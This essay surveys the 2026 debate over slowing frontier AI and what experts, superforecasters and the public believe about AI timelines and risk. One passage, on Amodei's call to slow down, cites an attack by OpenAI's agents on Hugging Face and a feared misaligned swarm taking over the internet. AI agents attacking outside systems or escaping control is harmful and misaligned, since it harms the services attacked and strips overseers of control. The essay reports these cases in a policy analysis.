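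Amodei was one of a group that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, for reasons he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks developers' choices change the odds of an AI disaster. In what he calls a "race to the top", a careful company could publish its safety methods, attract good people and so push its competitors to copy it. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

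One objection to starting a more careful laboratory is that it also speeds up the race. Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, then launched xAI later that year. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each may have been right about the laboratory he distrusted, but not every laboratory can be the most careful, and several companies are now racing to build what DeepMind set out to build almost alone.

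thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection to Anthropic in particular. By racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, the company encourages others to join both races, and thezvi thinks that even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low. He also doubts the story about recruits a little, since people who want a job at Anthropic may name a responsible practice because they expect the company to like it.

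Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But he believes Anthropic's record justifies the approach overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. If Anthropic has brought that moment forward by a year or two, it has removed as much time as he now wants to add. If it has done so by only a few weeks, because Google and OpenAI would have gone almost as fast without it, then better safety methods could easily outweigh the lost time. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time was lost, so the founders' argument is unproven. It is reasonable for any one company, but it gets weaker with each company that uses it.

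### Amodei's call to slow down

In a 38-page essay in January 2026, Amodei argued that it was untenable to stop or even substantially slow AI, because the recipe was simple and authoritarian countries would carry on. In the same essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes, he warned of "almost unimaginable power" and of damage on the scale of civilization. Eight months later he reversed his position on slowing AI, but not on stopping it.

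On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He thought a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach anyone much about how a dangerous system behaves. He compared trying to learn this from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

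Under his plan companies would keep training models, but more slowly, in three steps:

1. Each frontier laboratory lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* adds that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
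3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. A ban on uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself among the hardest.

He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States and its allies don't lose their lead because of a slower pace, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

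The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but they did not all endorse the same thing.

Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The next day he added that companies could begin without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. He had some grounds for this, because OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks.

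Musk wrote "Dario is right" and pointed to his earlier idea that competitors should test one another's models before release. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

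Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to a proposal he had published in July, which Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* summarises. Unlike Amodei, who wanted to slow down now, Hassabis wants an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

Zuckerberg rejected coordination. He argued that each laboratory should set its own pace because it faces significant liability if its models cause harm, and so has a strong incentive to prevent it. This argument is sensible for ordinary accidents but much weaker for the largest ones, since a company can't pay out more than it is worth and no one would be alive to sue after human extinction. Amodei wants to keep companies liable but also thinks liability isn't enough by itself.

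Aidan Gomez, who founded Cohere, a smaller competitor, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should write the rules for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

By November the first step seemed to be proving difficult. Thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and safe AI is possible. Only the first would no longer apply if every country paused together, and thezvi would like him to say plainly whether he would want a pause then.

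### Could one company simply stop?

Geoffrey Irving finds Amodei's call too weak because he thinks a company could stop on its own. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a similar point from the other side of the debate. He suspects that laboratories that ask for government help in slowing down really want protection from competitors.

Amodei replies that without a waiver, competition law could treat an agreement among companies to slow down as illegal collusion. That legal risk doesn't stop Anthropic from slowing down by itself.

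The better reply, made in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, is that every week a company holds back, its competitors can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. All the companies might prefer everyone to slow down, but none would want to go first. In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

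To lower this cost, Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a leading laboratory stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale research on capabilities, and resume if the others don't follow. Meanwhile, its researchers would work on alignment or on products.

The condition makes a large difference. In a made-up example, suppose a laboratory thinks it would gain 40 points if everyone paused and lose 5 if it paused alone for three months. Pausing first is then worthwhile if the chance that the others follow is above about 11%, where the expected gain (0.11 × 40) equals the expected loss (0.89 × 5). If pausing alone meant giving up for good and losing 60 points, the chance would have to be above 60%.

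Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. A company could instead promise to pause if the others do. Irving doubts that such a promise is easier to get, since companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors will do. But his own plan needs similar evidence once the pause has begun, because the company has to judge whether the others have really stopped before it decides to resume. It also has to be right about its competitors' motives, because they will carry on if they think the danger is small or see a chance to take the lead.

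OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a laboratory can stop alone for a short time without collapsing, but it is weak evidence about whether one could stop for several months. Still, Irving is right to object to the claim that companies have no choice, and founders who say the danger is this great should explain why they haven't at least tried a limited pause.

### Who moved first?

Some staff were open to slowing AI development before Amodei was. In March 2026, when he still opposed slowing down, Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) examined the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures, followed in July, and Amodei adopted its phrase in his September essay.

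But the letter's signatories also include company leaders, such as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Hassabis published his proposal in the same month, so there is no good reason to say he was following his staff.

Amodei also went further than the letter, which asked the US government to support work on the tools a slowdown would need, in case one became necessary. He said companies must slow down now. Irving wants more than that, as did some of the people who resigned. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic, told Reuters that at the current scale of training there was "no way to oversee" the systems.

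The difference between founder and staff is easier to see at Meta. Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg named chief scientist of the company's superintelligence laboratory in 2025, supported the employees' letter, writing that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Two months later Zuckerberg said that each company should set its own pace. But one senior scientist's view doesn't show what most of Meta's AI staff think.

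Amodei and his employees seem to have similar timelines. In a poll, most of Anthropic's staff expected AI to do research on its own by 2027, and Amodei has talked of powerful AI in 2027 or 2028. There is no such poll at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, so nobody can say whether their founders expect general AI sooner than their employees do.

There is even less evidence on fear of losing control. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Jacob Coxon similarly thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, though Altman had called superhuman AI a threat to human survival before the company existed. Founders may therefore be more worried than most of their staff. Amodei's public tone suggests the opposite.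 He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, whereas Evan Hubinger says that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve the problem for superintelligence. The two statements are compatible, since Amodei is describing what could happen and Hubinger is describing the current situation.

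## What do the public and professional forecasters expect?

Professional forecasters expect general AI around the middle of the century, later than nearly all founders of frontier laboratories do. The public expects even slower progress, though not on every question. Most Americans say that AI is likely to escape human control, but far fewer say they worry about it.

### Who is on the panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month for three years. AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each survey, so a change in its forecast dates may be partly due to different people answering. LEAP largely avoids that problem, and its organisers can later check the forecasts against events.

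LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers one round of answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so they are a very different group from AI Impacts' respondents, all of whom had published AI research.

Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, as Karger and colleagues explain. The public members are mostly keen participants from earlier research, and the organisers weight their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but probably not for enjoyment of forecasting.

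LEAP counts general AI as having arrived only when more than half the panel agrees that a commercially available system meets a demanding definition, which covers non-physical work.

### What "2050" leaves out

In the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance of general AI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' middle year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These years leave out the other 20%, which covers arrival after 2100, no arrival at all, and a panel that never agrees.

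The Forecasting Research Institute also published the years by which the experts' conditional forecast reaches 25% and 75%. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% and 60%.

| By | Chance if general AI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 by linear interpolation. That date is a better comparison with the AI Impacts researchers' date of 2042, and it makes the gap about fifteen years instead of eight. The superforecasters' date of 2047 would also move later for the same reason.

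LEAP's date is later than AI Impacts', even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and its experts answered sixteen months after AI Impacts' respondents, during a period of fast progress. This may be because LEAP requires a product on sale that beats excellent professionals and convinces a majority of the panel, and because many of its experts study policy or economics. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes.

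The experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Connacher Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts across all of LEAP's early questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Which group is fastest depends on the question

In the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the experts did on several questions, despite their reputation as sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on extinction risk, nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters.

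One of these questions used METR's test of how long a software task an AI model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Panelists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. For another question in the table, they forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 one of the century (electricity), level 9 one of the millennium (agriculture), and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

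| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not in the summary |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Effect on society by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Effect on society by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

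Superforecasters gave the earliest dates, but experts expected AI to matter slightly more to society. A superforecaster could reasonably expect both early dates and a smaller social effect, since software that passes a test can take years to change how people live. In the nine months between the two rounds of questions on social effects, superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, while the public hardly changed theirs.

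The superforecasters may have given earlier dates because METR publishes a chart with a clear trend, and generalists tend to extend trends. Experts may be more likely to think of reasons a trend should break.

The record on METR's test was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already more than the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Reaching eight hours would take fewer than one and a half further doublings, so the public's date of 2037 implies a sharp slowdown on this test.

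### Economists and the three scenarios

Karger and colleagues, several of whom also run LEAP, gave all their respondents the same three scenarios for AI in 2030. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
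- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it for those tasks. Respondents divided 100% among the scenarios, with these average results.

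| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

(The superforecasters' moderate figure is what remains after subtracting the other two.) Karger and colleagues published the AI experts' averages only in a chart. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reads the chart as showing that AI experts and the public were somewhat more optimistic about rapid progress than the others.

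Here superforecasters expected the slowest progress of any group and the public expected some of the fastest, the reverse of their order on the eight-hour tasks. The public's 18% may reflect uncertainty more than enthusiasm. Someone with no idea what will happen might give each scenario about a third, so a group with more uncertain people will put more weight on the least likely scenario.

The differences between groups are small. Their averages for the slow scenario are within seven percentage points of one another, while the middle half of AI experts gave answers ranging from 16.5% to 60%. Whether someone is an economist or an AI expert is therefore a poor predictor of how fast they expect AI to advance.

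The percentages may not be ordinary probabilities either, because respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match. An earlier LEAP question had a similar problem, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many respondents probably misread that long question as asking how likely each scenario was. If respondents misread this one too, the results are closer to ordinary probabilities than the wording implies.

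The groups rank differently again on economic growth. If the rapid scenario happened, the median AI expert would expect the US economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s. The median forecast was 4.5% for the public, 4.0% for superforecasters and 3.5% for economists. Economists thought rapid progress slightly more likely than superforecasters did, but expected it to produce less growth.

### Forecasts of harm

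The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's next round, which covered dangers. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

Most of this expected harm doesn't require AI to escape human control. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If a badly written program causes a hospital network to fail, for example, engineers can still switch the program off.

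Panelists also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%.

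The 10% matches the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, but the two numbers measure different things. LEAP's figure is conditional on rapid progress, which forecasters generally consider the least likely of the three scenarios, so the experts' overall estimate is presumably lower. But LEAP's figure covers only mass death, while AI Impacts' also covers permanent disempowerment. LEAP's experts might put the probability of disempowerment well above or well below 10%.

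### Pew's two kinds of control

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares how the two groups feel about AI, and it found a wide gap. It draws on surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, both from the second half of 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of them on policy, ethics or business.

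| | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Only the last row is about control, and it does not concern machines that resist shutdown. Someone who wants to stop a bank from using AI to judge a loan application would also say yes. The near-perfect agreement between experts and the public is therefore no evidence that both fear losing control of AI.

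Pew's interviews and open questions give more direct evidence about that fear. Eileen Yam of Pew told Wiblin that a notable share of people who described the risks of AI in their own words mentioned the films *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She pointed out that nobody made a feature film about a sinister smartphone. Wiblin also reports that 51% of experts would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public.

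Among experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

LEAP later asked a similar question about AI's effect on the US over twenty years. Its experts answered almost exactly as Pew's had, with 57.5% expecting a positive effect. But 42% of LEAP's public respondents also expected one, compared with 17% of Pew's. The passage of time probably doesn't explain this gap, because other Pew polls, cited by SmarterArticles, show that Americans have grown more concerned about AI. Different answer options could explain some of it. So could LEAP's recruitment of keen research participants, who may be much more hopeful about technology than other Americans. If they are, they may also predict faster AI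 progress than the average American would.

### Likely to happen, but not a worry

In the YouGov poll of October 2025, 63% of respondents thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control. Results from other surveys make it hard to take this figure at face value as evidence of what the public expects.

YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The 63% combines "somewhat likely" with "very likely". Two months earlier, for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov had asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In March 2026, for *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, it asked how concerned they were that a technology of any kind would end the human race. YouGov also did the fieldwork for a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which Anthropic (2026) published in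 June.

| Asked in | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI or robots are among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| October 2025 | AI is likely to advance beyond human control | 63% |
| November and December 2025 | Worried about rogue AI | 27% |
| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |

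Most of the variation must come from the questions, because the same company surveyed Americans each time and opinion can't have swung this much within seven months.

The first two rows contradict each other if people use "likely" to mean a chance above 50%. Anyone who gave AI more than a 50% chance of causing human extinction would have to rank it first, because humanity can go extinct only once. Only 16% put AI in their top three, far behind nuclear war at 55%. Some respondents may think that AI could destroy humanity without killing everyone, but that hardly explains the 37-point gap. Many people probably call anything they can easily imagine "somewhat likely", even if they would put its chance at one in ten or less.

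The answers from LEAP's public also suggest that most people don't expect AI to destroy humanity by 2050. Their median was a 35% chance that AI would cause an event that kills as few as 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by then. Anyone who expected extinction by that date would have to give a much higher probability.

Anthropic measured worry instead of likelihood, asking respondents to mark which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and to rate how worried they were. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Rogue AI came last at 27%, The Decoder reports.

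Respondents could mark as many harms as they liked, so the 27% is the share who worry about rogue AI at all, not just those for whom it is a main worry. Anthropic limited people to three hopes, of which curing disease was the most common.

If both samples represent Americans equally well, at least a quarter of the country thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity but doesn't worry about it. People can believe in a danger that seems distant or that they can do nothing about, and still worry more about losing their job next year. Job loss is also more familiar to them than a machine takeover, because it happens to people they know.

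Asking people whether something is likely therefore measures something different from asking whether it worries them, and neither question shows what probability they have in mind. The 63% is a share of people and the researchers' median of 10% is a probability, so comparing them doesn't show that the public is six times as pessimistic.

A newer poll has a similar problem. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's warning, Public First asked 2,064 US adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could sensibly choose "moderate", so the public and researchers may be closer than they appear in headlines. But the 17% who called it almost certain clearly differ from most researchers.

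Gallup didn't offer AI as an option in its March 2026 list of sixteen national worries, so the results don't show how much people care about it. But SmarterArticles also treats AI's absence from the list as a sign that they care little.

### Soon or not, prove it is safe

Americans give clearer answers about how they want advanced AI handled. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that warns about the technology, a majority thought companies should either never develop expert-level AI or develop it only after confirming that people can control it. Just under one in ten wanted companies to develop it at the normal pace of business or as fast as possible. Opposition to superhuman AI was stronger, and 30% wanted nobody ever to build it.

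Very few of them thought that either kind of AI would never arrive, though they expected superhuman AI much later. But in Anthropic's comparison of the public with its own staff, up to 40% of adults, depending on the task, said AI would never be able to do it. People may find it easier to believe that someone will build "expert-level AI" than to picture a machine making a Nobel-level discovery.

The campaign group had an interest in finding support for caution, but Anthropic, which sells AI, also found a good deal of it. In Anthropic's survey, 44% put "prioritise safety over growth" among the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, and 27% chose slowing development. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops. In the Public First poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue.

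These polls of the public, Pew's expert survey and LEAP's public sample cover only the United States, so they don't show whether people in other countries would also call a loss of control likely. Anthropic plans to extend its survey beyond the United States. The dates from LEAP's experts and superforecasters are for when a system exists anywhere in the world. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast American growth, though only 35% of them were from North America.

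## Does each group know what the others believe?

People often misjudge what others, even colleagues in their own field, believe about AI. Few surveys measure such guesses, and the most detailed one predates ChatGPT. But by 2015 people were already arguing about what AI researchers think.

### A list against a poll

After Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced fears about AI, several articles replied that the people who build it weren't worried. Popular Science ran one under the headline "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". The blogger Scott Alexander noticed that these articles kept quoting the same few researchers, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. He responded in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post listing researchers who were concerned.

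Alexander limited his list to prominent AI scientists who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from AI or about a near-term singularity, the point at which machines design ever better machines without human help. He listed ten living researchers, including Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on systems that learn by trial and error. He also included Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

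The list disproved the claim that no real AI researcher took the danger seriously. It couldn't show how many did, because Alexander had picked people for their strong views. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) recommended the list as a comprehensive review of prominent researchers' opinions, but it wasn't comprehensive. Not everyone on the list was afraid. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

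Alexander thought the two sides disagreed less than the press suggested. The sceptics he read said that human-level AI was far off and that banning research would be foolish, and leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both points. Even LeCun said that people should design precautions against an AI uprising, however unlikely and distant. Alexander thought the real disagreement was about how soon to start preparing.

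Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled AI researchers in March 2016. The AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions. The question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows answered, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

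| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Writing in MIT Technology Review that September, Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The last two rows add up to 92.5%, so on his reading nearly all the fellows were unworried. (By 2019 the article carried a milder headline, which said only that most experts thought AI less of a threat than readers might think.)

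Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had never asked the fellows whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni was counting one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts didn't worry. Bostrom, too, expected later dates than the researchers he had surveyed. People can think a danger is decades away and still want to start work on it now, as many do with climate change. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable, the total of the first three rows.

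Both headlines rely on the same 54 people, and neither describes their views well. A fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might have meant 2045 or 2500, and might have expected superintelligence to be harmless or deadly. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because a fellow who thought superintelligence would probably but not certainly arrive had no better answer to choose.

Dafoe and Russell also had evidence directly about danger. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, more than half of the 29 highly cited researchers who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is enough to refute Etzioni's headline, but it doesn't show that most experts feared extinction, because the sample was small and an outcome can be bad without being a catastrophe.

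In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as a source of unique data and wrote that time would tell on the rest.

When AI Impacts later asked researchers directly about extinction, it drew the opposite objection. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that such a question inherently promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He may be right that some respondents give a small probability only because they were asked for one. But Etzioni's poll shows that when a survey doesn't ask about danger, each side assumes the answer it prefers.

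### Guessing what colleagues think

To find out whether people misjudge their colleagues' views, a survey has to ask them both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues put both questions to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their paper *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They analysed answers from 327 researchers who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition.

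Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements and guessed what percentage of researchers in the field would agree, choosing from five bands (0% to 20%, 20% to 40%, and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses, counting each as the midpoint of its band.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
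| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

The 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues believed scale would be enough, but fewer than one in five did. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of ever larger models gave a false picture of what most researchers thought.

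Some of the error may come from respondents who don't know what their colleagues think. They will probably choose the middle band, which counts as 50%, so they will appear to overestimate a true figure of 17% and underestimate one of 82%. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility.

But ignorance can't explain every error. Half of the respondents thought that solving some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as a formal representation of a sentence's grammar. The average guess of that share was at least 12 points too low. Blind guesses would have been about right on average, so many respondents must have wrongly believed that their field had abandoned linguistics.

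The guesses about general AI were much closer to the actual answers. In the survey, 58% said that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% said that recent large models were significant steps towards it. The guesses were similarly split, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knows the subject is controversial. But people who had no idea would also have guessed about 50%, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. They also chose not to define general AI and didn't ask when it would arrive.

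More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. Those who were completely confident in their guesses were wrong by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. Only 5% of respondents were completely confident, though, so the 20.9 figure comes from very few people.

The sample could also have distorted the answers treated as correct. Academics made up 73% of it, more than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Academics and industry researchers disagreed on some questions, such as whether private firms had too much influence on the field (82% of academics thought so, compared with 58% in industry). A different sample might well have agreed more often that scale would be enough. But for the guess of 47% to be correct,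 the researchers who didn't take part would have had to agree nearly three times as often as those who did.

The date is a bigger limitation. ChatGPT came out about six months later, and researchers' views on scaling and their guesses about one another may have changed a great deal since then.

### Researchers and the public guess each other's forecasts

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 published AI researchers and 825 US adults to forecast when an AI system would have subjective experience, and then to guess the median forecast of their own group and of the other group (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). A system with subjective experience would perceive and feel things from its own point of view. As in the AI Impacts surveys, half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and half gave years for fixed probabilities.

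| Forecast | Actual median | Researchers' median guess | Public's median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: chance by 2034 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Public: chance by 2034 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Researchers: year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 |
| Public: year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 |

With both wordings, each group thought the other expected such a system sooner than it really did. Members of the public who named years thought researchers expected it 15 years sooner than they did themselves, but the two groups' median answers were the same. Those who gave probabilities thought researchers would give a higher figure than the public, but researchers gave a lower one.

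When respondents named years, each group guessed its own median exactly, but this doesn't prove that they knew what their peers believed. If everyone assumes that others agree with them, the median guess will equal the median answer. Researchers evidently didn't all make this assumption about probabilities, because they guessed 50% for a group whose actual median was 25%. Many may have chosen 50% because they didn't know. Dreksler and colleagues can't say whether the errors came from the wording or from something particular to the subject.

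The survey asked about subjective experience, which limits what it can show about general AI. Most of the researchers thought AI could do demanding human work, such as being a therapist or a judge, without feeling anything, so their dates for subjective experience are not dates for general AI. People probably also hear less about when experts expect machines to have feelings than about when they expect general AI, so they have less to base a guess on. The survey does show that people can badly misjudge another group's forecast, and that changing the wording can change the error.

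Neither survey covered founders or superforecasters, or looked at laboratory staff separately. No respondent guessed when another group expected general AI or how controllable that group thought it would be. Anthropic could easily have collected some evidence on this in August 2026 by asking its staff and the public to guess each other's answers about Nobel-level discoveries.

### How a field can stay silent

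Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group hold a view but wrongly think that few others share it. It can keep the whole group quiet without anyone lying.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 researchers in a department think AI could become uncontrollable. Five say so openly, and the other 55 would speak up only if they believed that at least 30 colleagues agreed. They hear only five people say it, so they conclude that the view is rare and stay silent, which makes it look rare to everyone else. An anonymous poll could change this within a week, because each of the 55 would learn that 59 colleagues agree.

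Michael and colleagues describe how such mistakes can harm a field. A young researcher may avoid an important topic because reviewers seem unlikely to value it, and others may spend much of a paper defending a view that most of their readers already hold. The survey found a milder form of the problem. On scaling, 83% of respondents doubted that existing methods would be enough, while the average guess implied that 53% did. A doubter who believed that guess would have greatly underestimated the majority but still expected to be part of it.

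The evidence of pluralistic ignorance about fear of AI is mostly anecdotal. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell as saying that senior researchers who had never shown concern in public privately thought the field needed to take the issue very seriously. David McAllester, another researcher on the blog's list, wrote that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI. Both could be right if some researchers dismissed the idea in public but took it more seriously in private.

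Researchers also had a professional reason to be careful. LeCun complained in 2013 that hype had "killed AI" four times in five decades, and inflated expectations can lead to cuts in research budgets. Researchers who feared more cuts might have avoided both promising superintelligence and warning about it.

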